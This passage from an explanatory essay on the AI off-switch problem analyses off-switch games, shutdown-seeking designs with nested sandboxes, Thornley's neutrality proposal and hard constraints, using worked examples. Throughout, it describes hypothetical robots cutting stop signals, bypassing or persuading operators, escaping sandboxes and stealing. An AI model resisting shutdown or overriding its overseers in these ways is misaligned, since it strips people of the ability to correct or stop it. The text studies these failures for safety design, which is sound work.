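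A rational human lets the robot act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never worse than acting, which yields U, or than switching off, which yields 0, so it can't be worse on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4.

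| Robot's move | If the action is worth 10 | If it is worth −8 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring to the human has an expected value 3.2 higher than acting, which equals the expected harm she prevents (0.4 × 8). In general, the gain over the next best move is the smaller of the expected harm she prevents and the expected benefit she lets through. Both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

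This is a stronger result than indifference, because the uncertain robot would give up as much as 3.2 to repair a broken off switch, whereas the indifferent robot wouldn't give up even 0.1. The uncertain robot also has no reason to switch itself off, since it would then lose the 6 it expects from deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the proof to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Here, the information is the human's choice.

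### What certainty does to the robot

If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth 2.8, the expected value of acting is unchanged, but the robot can no longer learn anything about that value from the human. If she never errs, deferring to her also yields 2.8, so the robot gains nothing by it. If she wrongly stops the robot one time in ten, deferring yields 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52, so the robot bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the value will defer only to a human who never errs.

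Bypassing the switch takes no effort in their game. If it took an effort of 1, as cutting the signal does for the fetching robot, the robot that is certain of its objective would tolerate her mistakes, because it would lose only 0.28 from them. But it would still gain nothing from having the switch.

The fetching robot is certain of its objective. Its cost function values the errand at 10 whether or not anyone objects, so a stop order gives it no information about the errand's value, even if the human is always right. Suppose she stops the robot in the game 40% of the time, precisely when the action would do 8 units of harm. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 2.8 and has learned how often she intervenes, it expects only 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68 from deferring, because it counts each of her correct stop orders as a mistake.

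Uncertainty makes the robot far more tolerant of real mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, the uncertain robot still expects 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 3.2 = 5.08 from deferring. It would defer until her error rate reached about 35%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out a version in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

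Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that the human lets an action worth U go ahead, π′ is how quickly that chance rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's gain from her choices depending on U. The second is the loss it would suffer if she overruled it at random. A confident robot has a small σ, so it has little to gain.

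Sometimes the robot should bypass the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident in a wrong belief would treat a competent adult the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

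Later work replaced the robot's assumed belief with one it learns. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a human tells the robot which options she prefers, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons and decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or let her choose. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that used only its single best estimate of her tastes never let her choose. Robots that considered a range of possible tastes sometimes did, even when they computed that range only roughly.

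In their game, a robot that is certain of its objective is indifferent between acting and deferring to a human who never errs, but only if asking her takes no effort. If asking takes any effort, the robot won't defer, because her answer can't change its mind. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the off switch shouldn't penalize the robot for communicating with them.

This matters for any learned part of LeCun's cost module. A frozen network of the kind Byrnes imagined would give each scene a single number, which wouldn't indicate whether the scene resembled any that people had rated.

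### A fixed formula is not a certain objective

None of this requires the planner's formula to change while it acts. Let θ stand for one possible set of human preferences and C_θ for the cost function that goes with it. A planner could minimise

J(plan) = Σ_θ P(θ | observations) · E[C_θ(plan)].

Engineers could hardwire this formula, including the rule for updating the probabilities, and the cost of delivering an item would still change as the planner's observations changed the probabilities. One can also think of human preferences as a hidden part of the state of the world, like an obstacle behind a closed door. The cost function is fixed, but the planner has to infer one of its inputs.

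This position depends on the difference between a fixed objective and a known one, which the phrase "fixed objective" obscures. Russell's argument is about objectives that are both fixed and known, and the off-switch game drops only the assumption that the planner knows its objective. A planner that is certain of its cost function can already learn from a stop order that someone is standing in its path, but one that is uncertain of it can also learn that people mind something it had thought harmless.

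The fetching robot example shows the difference in numbers. The chance of an order is still 0.2, and cutting the signal still takes an effort of 1. But the robot now believes that a human will send an order only if she doesn't want the item delivered, in which case the penalty for delivering it is 18 instead of 0. The penalty for not delivering it is still 10.

| First action | Robot certain that delivery costs 0 | Robot that takes an order as evidence |
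|---|---|---|
| Leave the signal alone | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Cut off the signal | 1 | 1 + 0.2 × 18 = 4.6 |

The uncertain robot does not interfere with the signal. It also obeys an order to stop without an added penalty for continuing, because it would lose 10 by stopping and 18 by continuing. Nobody had to adjust a reward to match how much the errand was worth to the robot.

Averaging over possible preferences isn't enough by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a planner that can't learn anything more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average. If a designer wrote five candidate guardrails and had the planner minimise their mean, the result would be an ordinary planner with that mean as its fixed guardrail. For the uncertainty to matter, a shutdown order has to change the weights the planner gives the candidates, and the planner has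 to foresee that change.

To plan while uncertain about its objective, LeCun's architecture would need more than a plain cost module. It would need a range of candidate sets of preferences broad enough to include the right one, with a starting probability for each. Its world model would need to predict what people with each set of preferences would do, including when they would try to switch the planner off. Its search would need to account for how an order would change the planner's beliefs and therefore its later actions.

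In the design LeCun has described, the intrinsic cost doesn't represent uncertainty about whether it matches what people want, and the critic only learns to predict that cost. If an order interrupts the robot, the critic may get better at predicting interruptions without rating the errand any worse. A guardrail for obeying humans would penalize disobedience, but it wouldn't make the planner treat the order as information about what people want.

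His insistence on immutable costs doesn't rule out the change, since J itself can be immutable. But the change would defeat part of his purpose in making costs immutable. The fixed formula would amount to "do what people probably want", and what that meant in practice would depend mostly on learned estimates of their preferences and behaviour. Engineers could still inspect the probabilities after an accident, but they couldn't guarantee in advance what the robot would count as harm.

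### When the right answer is missing

Carey objects that the theorem protects people only if the robot's hypotheses about them are right. In his game with the faulty machine, one path is worth either 2 or −50 to people, depending on their preferences, while a safe alternative is always worth 1. A machine with the correct reward function should listen to people, because their answer shows which path is better.

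A sign error turns the −50 into +54. The machine is still uncertain which of the two sets of preferences people have, but the dangerous path now looks better under both, so nothing people say can make it stop. The result could be the same if the two values were wrong in some less obvious way, or if the machine initially gave the correct preferences a probability of zero.

Carey thinks such errors are realistic, because exact reasoning over every possible set of values is intractable and programmers will have to approximate. An off switch is meant for cases where everything else has failed, including the programmers' work on the prior. He therefore wants shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people have verified.

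This favours LeCun's preference for hardwired obedience, but hardwired obedience and uncertainty fail together more often than one would hope. Hardwired obedience makes the robot follow an order once it arrives, and uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let it arrive. When the prior is wrong, that reason can disappear, and Carey's machine takes the path around the button, so the order never arrives.

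Starting with a much broader prior can also make a planner less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received noisy evidence of a customer's preferences, and varied how uncertain it remained. More uncertainty made the robot more likely to defer, but it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Beyond that point, its usefulness fell, and the drop was steeper when it had more actions to choose from, and a general-purpose planner has a great many.

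Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an AI might not defer even without a programming error: it might not value learning, and it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

The first reason could apply to the planner in LeCun's slides, because the slides allow it to plan for the worst case. In the example with values of 10 and −8, the worst case is −8 if the robot acts and 0 if it switches itself off. Deferring to a perfect human also has a worst case of 0, so the robot has no preference between deferring and switching itself off. If the human might let a harmful action through, the worst case of deferring is −8, and the robot switches itself off. The robot gives no weight to the chance of learning something useful.

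The second reason is that an order may not reflect what the person wants. She may send it because she is frightened, misinformed or acting for someone else. The more likely the robot thinks this is, the more it will treat her orders as random interruptions. In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues identify one source of such doubt in how developers collect preferences. People who have to choose between two answers they can't compare may choose differently the next time, and a robot learning from them will mistake this for irrationality. Letting people decline to choose would remove that error.

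### Deference that fades

As a robot learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. The table shows this for the running example, as further evidence raises the probability that the action is good. The last column gives the error rate at which the robot would start to bypass the human, if she errs equally often on good and bad actions.

| Probability that the action is worth 10 | Gain from deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate the robot accepts |
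|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.8% |

Once the planner assigns a probability of 0.99 to its action being right, it gains nothing by deferring to a human who is wrong one time in a hundred. If asking the human took any effort, the planner would stop deferring at a lower probability.

A confident robot that bypasses its user is acting as a good assistant only if its confidence is justified. If it has learned what she wants correctly, bypassing her does more good than harm by her own standards, and she loses little by having no veto. The off switch is supposed to protect people when the robot's confidence is not justified, but they can't check this from outside, because a robot that is 99% sure and wrong behaves just like one that is 99% sure and right.

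Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a somewhat better reason to expect a robot to keep deferring to a human. Even a robot that knew exactly what she wanted might lack a fact that she has, and so might choose an action she knows would be disastrous. Her decision about whether to switch it off would therefore still give it useful information after it had learned her preferences. But the researchers acknowledge that in their model, this decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source, such as a household robot that can read its owner's messages, might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

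### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original game gives the human all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the AI still want the same thing, and the human is still perfectly rational, but each sees only part of the situation.

In their main example, she wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has some code that works on one version or the other, again with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these values:

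| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can base her decision only on her own version. She refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code sometimes fails, but harmlessly, and she can now infer from a request that the code is modern. These strategies are the unique best pair, and under them the AI runs the code without asking her half the time.

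Giving the human more information can make the AI defer to her less often, although Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if she observes everything it observes. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always defers when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, the best strategy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but she gets to decide less often. Letting the AI send her slightly more information can have the same effect, but if it can tell her everything it has observed, it can defer every time without loss.

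These results are less alarming than a robot cutting a wire to finish its errand, because each bypass makes the human better off on average. But they show that maximising her expected benefit and preserving her control are different aims, even for an AI with exactly her preferences. If the AI were slightly wrong about her preferences, she would lose control and might not be better off.

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides from her own information and draws no conclusions from being asked by the AI. More information can then make her decisions worse, so an AI acting in her interest could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

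### Deference without uncertainty

Deference can also come from sources other than uncertainty about preferences. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) put a layer of control around an AI whose own policy stays fixed. At each step, the AI chooses to "play" or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". Oversight takes effect only if the AI asks, so it depends on the AI submitting voluntarily.

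The AI and the human receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The AI doesn't have to infer anyone's preferences. It asks because the fixed policy would otherwise lead to a penalty, and the human can replace the next action with a safe one.

Overman and Bayati tested this on a grid by putting lava across an efficient route that the original policy had already learned. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always removes the danger, the AI and the human therefore gain by using it whenever the immediate risk is above 0.4%. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and only picked a random safe step. At first, about 15% of steps were unsafe. After 2,500 rounds of training, none were, and the rate of asking and overseeing had fallen from about half to 28.2%.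 They also trained language models on 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and payment services, with a second language model playing the human.

This is closer to LeCun's proposal than anything in the off-switch game, and it shows that a fixed, fully known objective can make an AI seek correction. But the AI does so here because the human supplies a safe action that its fixed policy lacks, and because the reward already lists what counts as unsafe. If the designers left a hazard off the list, the AI would have no reason to ask about it, and the penalty for asking would give it a slight reason not to. The fetching robot would ask for supervision near a stairwell that its cost function penalized, but would still avoid an operator who objected to the errand itself.

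*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the choice between playing and asking but brings back uncertainty on both sides. Only the human knows her preferences, and only the AI knows how good its proposal is. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is failing. Grabbing the item would be worth −840 to the operator, but she can't see the damage and thinks there is only a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe grab would be worth 430, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed.

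Asking her loses 100. If she treats a request as a formality, she will approve it, so the robot gains nothing by asking and brings down the shelf, which both of them wanted to avoid. If she understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it as soon as it asks.

Deference here depends as much on how she interprets the request as on what the robot wants. Over repeated rounds, she may learn from the accidents. The robot can also ask even when it expects her to ignore the request, so that she takes the next one seriously. Tong shows that asking this way is better than never asking if the robot thinks it likely enough that she would mind the damage.

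## The case for planners that seek shutdown or will not trade against it

An uncertain planner keeps its off switch working only while it expects to learn something from the person who controls the switch. *Shutdown-seeking AI*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson, removes that condition by making shutdown the planner's goal. According to Elliott Thornley's theorem, an agent with a preference about its shutdown button will act on that preference, so Thornley proposes agents that give up nothing to delay or hasten shutdown.

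### Shutdown as the main goal

A reward of 1,000 for stopping makes the fetching robot trigger its own stop order and leave the item in the storeroom. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) that designers could use this behaviour as a failsafe. Just as a boiler's safety valve opens when the pressure reaches a certain level, a machine whose main goal is to be off would stop once it became capable enough to reach its off switch.

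The usual plan is to watch for dangerous capabilities and switch the machine off when they appear, but by then the machine may be able to prevent the shutdown. In Conitzer's scheme, those same capabilities cause the shutdown. Nobody has to recognize that the machine has become dangerous, or give up the benefits of running it.

According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), in 2016 Martin, Everitt and Hutter described an agent that gets zero reward at shutdown and negative reward everywhere else. If the agent knows its environment, it shuts itself down immediately. This makes it fairly safe but not very useful, so getting it to do work requires further arrangements.

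Conitzer offers two remedies, which Goldstein and Robinson also discuss. Designers can put the switch out of the machine's reach and give it a secondary goal for when it can't reach the switch. Or they can leave shutdown as its only goal and promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job. In both cases, a robot meant to fetch an item, if too weak to reach the switch, does best by fetching the item.

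Only a dangerous machine should be able to reach the shutdown button, so Conitzer puts the machine inside two nested sandboxes with a simple button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as engineers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability people would worry about is enough to break out of it. If they worry about unrestricted web access, they can set up a public page that opens the inner sandbox when the machine visits it, and tell the machine the address. If they worry about manipulation, they can have the inner sandbox open when the machine solves puzzles about what other people believe, which should be easier than manipulating a real person.

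The wording of the goal matters too. A machine told to press the button might find a way to press it without switching off, and then keep pressing to make sure. Telling it to be off instead might lead it to choose a drastic method, such as blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down, quickly and with little effect on anything else. He admits that "little effect" is hard to specify.

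### Threats, restarts and wasted effort

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that a shutdown-seeking machine might behave badly on purpose so that people switch it off, and that it might do serious harm while making sure nobody can ever turn it back on.

Conitzer argues that a machine able to manipulate people should already have an easier way out, and that if it doesn't, the designers have made the inner sandbox too strong. This argument works better for sophisticated manipulation than for crude threats, because a robot that can't solve a puzzle about beliefs can still drop a crate near someone. Promising to switch the robot off after a delivery helps, because misbehaving would then only get it switched off sooner. People could also refuse to switch off a robot that threatens them, but that would leave a dangerous machine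 running.

A machine whose goal is to stay off permanently has a reason to destroy its backups so that it can't be restarted, but a machine whose goal is achieved for good once the button is pressed does not. Conitzer worries more that people might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the machine, which would make the failsafe pointless, and that competing developers might do this repeatedly.

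The machine might also spend all its time trying to get out and reach its shutdown switch. Conitzer thinks designers can make giving up after a short while its best option. This is possible if shutdown has a finite value. Suppose the fetching robot values shutdown at 1,000 and loses 1 for the effort of each attempt to reach the switch. It keeps trying until the next attempt has less than about a one in a thousand chance of success, then fetches the item. But if shutdown has absolute priority over the errand, the robot never gives up, because any chance of reaching the switch is worth more than the item.

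A machine could also work well for years and then solve its puzzle after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that a machine either solves immediately or never solves.

He then sets out the assumptions a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous set of capabilities, there must be a lower set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. People must test a machine with capabilities between the two before they build anything stronger. That machine must go straight to the button, and people must then stop building stronger ones. If all this holds, nobody builds a dangerous machine. The assumptions are strong, as he says, and the last depends on human restraint rather than the machine's goal.

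Conitzer worries that training a machine to complete every objective might lead it to finish its secondary task before shutting down. LeCun's design would ease this worry because its cost function is explicit, so engineers can read which goal comes first.

A shutdown-seeking planner meets the first two of the five criteria, since it has a strong reason to obey a stop order and no reason to prevent one. It violates the third by design. It may not meet the fourth, because it might build other machines to make sure that its shutdown succeeds. The fifth requires it to pursue its normal goal, but it does so only when it can't reach the switch or has to do that work to reach it.

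### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is one complete course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer the trajectory where it does better work if shutdown comes at the same time in both, but it has no preference if the shutdown times differ.

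Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Lacking a preference in this sense differs from indifference. If the fetching robot were indifferent between stopping empty-handed and finishing its errand, making the errand slightly more valuable would make it prefer finishing, but under Thornley's condition it would still choose at random. His theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because the part about usefulness assumes that an agent without a preference regards the two options as equally good.

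A robot that chooses at random whether to cut its stop signal would be no improvement. In reply to this objection, Thornley says that real choices are between lotteries, which assign a probability to each trajectory. Cutting the signal makes an early stop unlikely but not impossible, so both actions allow the same trajectory lengths with different probabilities. He argues that a competent agent never assigns any length a probability of zero, because no later evidence could then change that probability.

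Thornley next argues that an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. He calls this neutrality. Suppose an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to choose which flavour to give away. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

Two lengths matter for the fetching robot. Either a stop order arrives on the way or none ever does, and Thornley counts the second case as a length too. We assume that the robot stops when an order arrives, and that a 0.001 chance of an order remains after it disables the switch. The table also includes the ladder, where halting is harmful, and the ramp, where halting is safe.

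| Option | Cost if an order arrives | Cost if none does | Ordinary expected cost | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Disable the switch | 11 | 1 | 1.01 | 6 |
| Ladder (plan A) | 60 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Ramp (plan B) | 11 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Disabling the switch is worse by 1 whether or not an order arrives. Its only advantage is making the better case more likely, which a neutral robot does not value.

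Neutrality alone can't decide between the ladder and the ramp, because the ladder is cheaper without an order and dearer with one. For such choices Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. The agent works out its expected utility for each possible length and adds these up, leaving out how likely each length is. In terms of cost, it minimises

J(plan) = Σ_l w_l · E[C | length l, plan],

where designers fix the weights w_l in advance. With equal weights the robot takes the ramp, so it prepares for a shutdown that it does nothing to prevent.

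The derivation needs a common scale for lives of different lengths. Thornley would set one by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles. One gamble offers an even chance of a short life that earns a dollar or a long life that earns nothing. The other offers an even chance of a short life that earns nothing or a long life that earns a dollar. This indifference means that a dollar counts the same in both lives. He can then move small amounts of utility from one length to another, without changing how the agent ranks the option, until one option is better at every length and neutrality determines which option the agent prefers.

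The weights needn't be equal. If the weight on a stop order is w, the ladder scores 60w and the ramp 1 + 10w, so the robot takes the ramp whenever w is above 0.02. It leaves the switch alone at any weight. The planner acts as if nothing it does can change its chance of being shut down at any moment, although it may know the real chances.

Thornley counts this as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's indifferent agents. The advantage is clear for the ladder but less so for a broken receiver. He suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a signal. Under that definition, a repair that takes an effort of 0.1 raises both costs by 0.1, and its only other effect is to make receipt more likely, so the robot doesn't repair the receiver. Designers could instead define length by when a person sends the order and penalize the robot for running after that, which would give it a reason to make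 the repair.

A planner that will not trade against shutdown can still avoid physical accidents, because being hit by a car is not a shutdown signal. In one of Thornley's examples, a robot can cross a busy road now, with an even chance of earning 4 or nothing, or wait and be sure of earning 3. The shutdown signal comes at the same time either way, so the robot compares an expected 2 from crossing with a certain 3 from waiting, and it waits.

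### Whether one scalar cost can implement the rule

J is a single number for each plan, so a planner can search for the plan with the lowest J. But no fixed cost on states produces J as an ordinary expected cost. To write J as an expectation, engineers would have to multiply the cost of each outcome by w_l / P(l | plan). With equal weights, the cost of a future with a stop order is multiplied by 2.5 when the chance of an order is 0.2, and by 500 once the robot has cut that chance to 0.001. A guardrail in LeCun's cost module scores the predicted state, so it can't apply different multipliers to the same state. Engineers would have to change how the planner averages over possible futures.

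Clark acknowledges that his veto argument doesn't cover Thornley's agents, because it assumes preferences that fit one real-valued measure. But Thornley shows that a Neutrality+ agent can rank any two lotteries that allow the same lengths, so a single measure does exist for realistic choices. The agent instead breaks the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse their order. Agents that break this axiom can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off, and Thornley worries that they might alter their own preferences to avoid this. He expects such changes to use up resources and be easy to notice. An immutable objective of the kind LeCun wants would help rule them out.

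The practical difficulty is that the planner's world model must accurately estimate what happens in the one case in a thousand where an order arrives despite a disabled switch, and training data will contain few such cases. If the model rounds the chance down to zero and the program skips impossible cases, disabling the switch scores 1 and leaving it alone scores 5, so the robot disables it.

Engineers could avoid this problem with Taylor's causal indifference, which simulates each plan once with an order and once without. It gives the same scores in the table, but the two methods give different results when orders depend on how things are going.

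### What the rule gets wrong

Suppose, as before, that there is a 30% chance that the item is out of stock. If the robot does nothing about it, it expects to lose 10 with a stop order and 3 without one, for an average score of 6.5. For an effort of 1, it can arrange for a stop order to arrive whenever the item is missing. The item is then in stock whenever no order arrives, so the robot loses 11 with an order and only 1 without. This lowers its score to 6, so it makes the arrangement. With the two simulations, the same arrangement scores 7.5, which is worse than doing nothing, because leaving the order out of a simulation doesn't change whether the item is in stock.

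Thornley concedes that his agents manage the news in this way. He replies that they have to bind themselves before the news arrives, for example by building a device, because afterwards they won't give up resources to seek or resist shutdown. Building a device takes resources, and an agent that won't give up any to stay on won't give up any to hide the device either.

Recklessness is a more basic problem. In Thornley's example, an agent can work honestly for $1, with a 1% chance of being shut down before it earns another $100, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down before it earns that $100. Working brings in $100 on average, and stealing brings in $3. A neutral agent steals, because it ends up with $2 instead of $1 if it is shut down early and $102 instead of $101 if it isn't. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares this to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay tax because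 you will be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail.

Thornley answers that people can switch the thief off, retrain it to dislike stealing and try again. Only neutrality has to be right the first time, and he thinks it is much simpler to train than a full set of human values. This is a good answer when the harm is visible and people can repair it, but it fails if the first reckless act does permanent damage.

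Neutrality also makes a robot less useful. A neutral robot won't give up even 0.1 to tell its operator that the corridor is clear if the only benefit is avoiding a pointless stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that such losses have no upper limit, since running for longer may add any amount of value.

Neutrality keeps the robot from interfering only if interfering would leave it worse off. If dismantling the receiver yields a spare part worth 0.1 more than the effort, doing so lowers the score from 5 to 4.9, so the robot dismantles the receiver. Carey and Holtman found the same weakness in indifferent agents. Thornley thinks such cases will be rare, because resources used for resistance usually can't also serve the agent's goal. An agent might accidentally build a factory on top of its only off button, but people can install several buttons.

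He also notes that even a weak and inconsistent aversion to tampering would make resistance disadvantageous more often. This makes it much easier for LeCun's guardrails to work, because a tampering penalty has to outweigh only a neutral planner's incidental gain, which is 0.1 here, rather than everything an ordinary planner stands to lose from an order.

An agent could also have a reason to resist shutdown if it may take staying on afterward as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to achieve more in its longer life. Thornley replies that staying on after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist very little and seldom succeed.

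Neutrality+ satisfies the second and third of the five criteria when interference leaves the agent worse off at every length and the agent can't gain by managing the news. Meeting the first still requires a power cut or a penalty for continuing to run, because the rule only governs choices made under uncertainty about when shutdown will come. On the fourth, Thornley expects agents to build helpers by copying themselves, which would make the helpers neutral too. A neutral planner would fit other helpers with stop receivers only if its cost function penalized machines that keep running after a stop order, but unlike an indifferent planner, it would act on that penalty. Neutrality+ does worst on the fifth criterion, as the thief example shows.

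### Training agents to be neutral

Engineers building LeCun's design could write the rule into the planner. Thornley wants to train agents to follow it through trial-and-error learning, so his experiments are more relevant to LeCun's fast mode, which acts without searching.

Thornley and colleagues placed simple agents in small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. In the main grid, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run.

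The agents play 64 runs in a row without being able to tell one from another. The reward for a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where c is the coin's value, m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length, i is the number of the run, k is the number of possible lengths, and N is how often the agent has already chosen this length. They set λ at 0.9. If an agent picks a long run first and then another, its second reward is multiplied by about 0.95. If it switches to a short run, the multiplier is about 1.05. The agent can't alternate on purpose, because it doesn't know which run it is in, so the best it can do is to choose the length at random and collect the best coin for that length. The paper proves this for any series of more than one run.

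Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness as the share of the coin value available at the chosen length that the agent collected.

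| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Same-length discount | 0.9945 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the delay button, while the others pressed it about half the time. The new reward didn't noticeably slow learning. In another grid, the researchers stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so designers need only a rough idea of how much an agent could achieve for each length of life.

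The usefulness score overstates how well these agents do, because it doesn't count what they lose by choosing a short run. A larger problem is that random choice doesn't establish neutrality in Thornley's sense. An agent that chooses randomly whether to press a delay button, when pressing it requires no sacrifice, has not yet faced a choice in which it must give up reward to change the odds of shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent wouldn't give up reward to change those odds, but they leave the test to later work.

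*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reward to deep reinforcement-learning agents and uses it to fine-tune two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reports that the agents generalise to being neutral and useful. This answers the complaint that the method suits only toy agents with a table of actions, though the models are still small.

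### Obedience above the task at any exchange rate

Thornley's proposal stops the planner from trading one length of life against another, while Benavoli and colleagues use a strict priority ordering to stop it from trading obedience against the task. Their planner compares two plans on obedience first and considers the task only if they tie. Ordinary penalties have the Archimedean property, which means that enough small penalties add up to more than any large one. Benavoli and colleagues drop this property for shutdown, so no number of errands can outweigh one refusal to stop. They suggest adding further levels for other instructions, such as ranking a developer's instructions to a language model above a user's.

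They add that a preference that depends on the human's latest instruction is hard to learn from data. But LeCun's engineers would write it in by hand. They would need to store two numbers for each plan instead of one, which is not a serious obstacle for a search.

The contents of the top level matter more than its priority. If that level covers only the response to an order, the fetching robot still cuts the signal, as it did under a large penalty. Adding Nayebi's terms for the off switch and truthfulness would stop that, but the robot could still use true statements to talk the operator out of giving an order.

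A strict ordering therefore meets the first criterion whatever the stakes, but it meets the second, third and fourth only to the extent that designers have ranked avoiding the forbidden behaviour above the task. It puts the fifth at risk. If setting out carries a one in a million chance that the robot will miss an order to stop and keep going, and staying in the dock carries none, a robot that ranks obedience strictly first never leaves. With a finite penalty of 1,000 for failing to stop, the same risk lowers the expected value of setting out by only 0.001, so the robot sets out, but it would also ignore an order to stop if the errand were worth more than 1,000.

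## Whether hard constraints, short horizons or a limited world model remove the incentive

Even if the fetching robot ranks obedience strictly above its errand, it can still cut its stop signal, because it can't disobey an order it never receives. The same problem affects the version of LeCun's design that 鉅亨網 described, in which the planner rejects every plan it predicts will break a safety constraint. Without a new kind of objective, a planner might still leave its off switch working if it plans only a few steps ahead, if its world model leaves out the switch, or if its search is too weak to find a way around it.

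### Hard constraints

Suppose the constraint is "if ordered to stop, stop". The robot can satisfy it by obeying any order, with an expected loss of 2, or by cutting the signal so that no order arrives, with a loss of 1. It therefore cuts the signal, as it did when the penalty for continuing to run after an order to stop was unlimited.

*Human Control* sets out two stricter conditions, which count a person's requests whether or not they reach the machine. Let H = 0 mean that a person asks for shutdown, and S = 0 that the machine and any helpers shut down. A machine is obedient "on distribution" if

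P(H = 0 and S ≠ 0) = 0,

which covers only the requests that actually arise under its policy. It is obedient in the full sense if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where do(H = 0) means that someone inserts a request whether or not one would have come. A robot that cuts the wire fails even the first condition if its operator might still ask it to stop. But a robot that would ignore every request can meet the first condition by making sure that nobody asks, for instance by staying out of sight. It fails the second, because it would run on after an inserted request.

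Engineers could therefore have the planner simulate a shutdown order at each step of every candidate plan, and discard the plan if the robot would keep running. This is the best form of hard constraint. It detects a cut wire or a helper without a receiver, whatever method the robot used, and requires only more simulation. It doesn't detect persuasion, because a robot that has talked its operator out of giving an order would still stop if she gave one.

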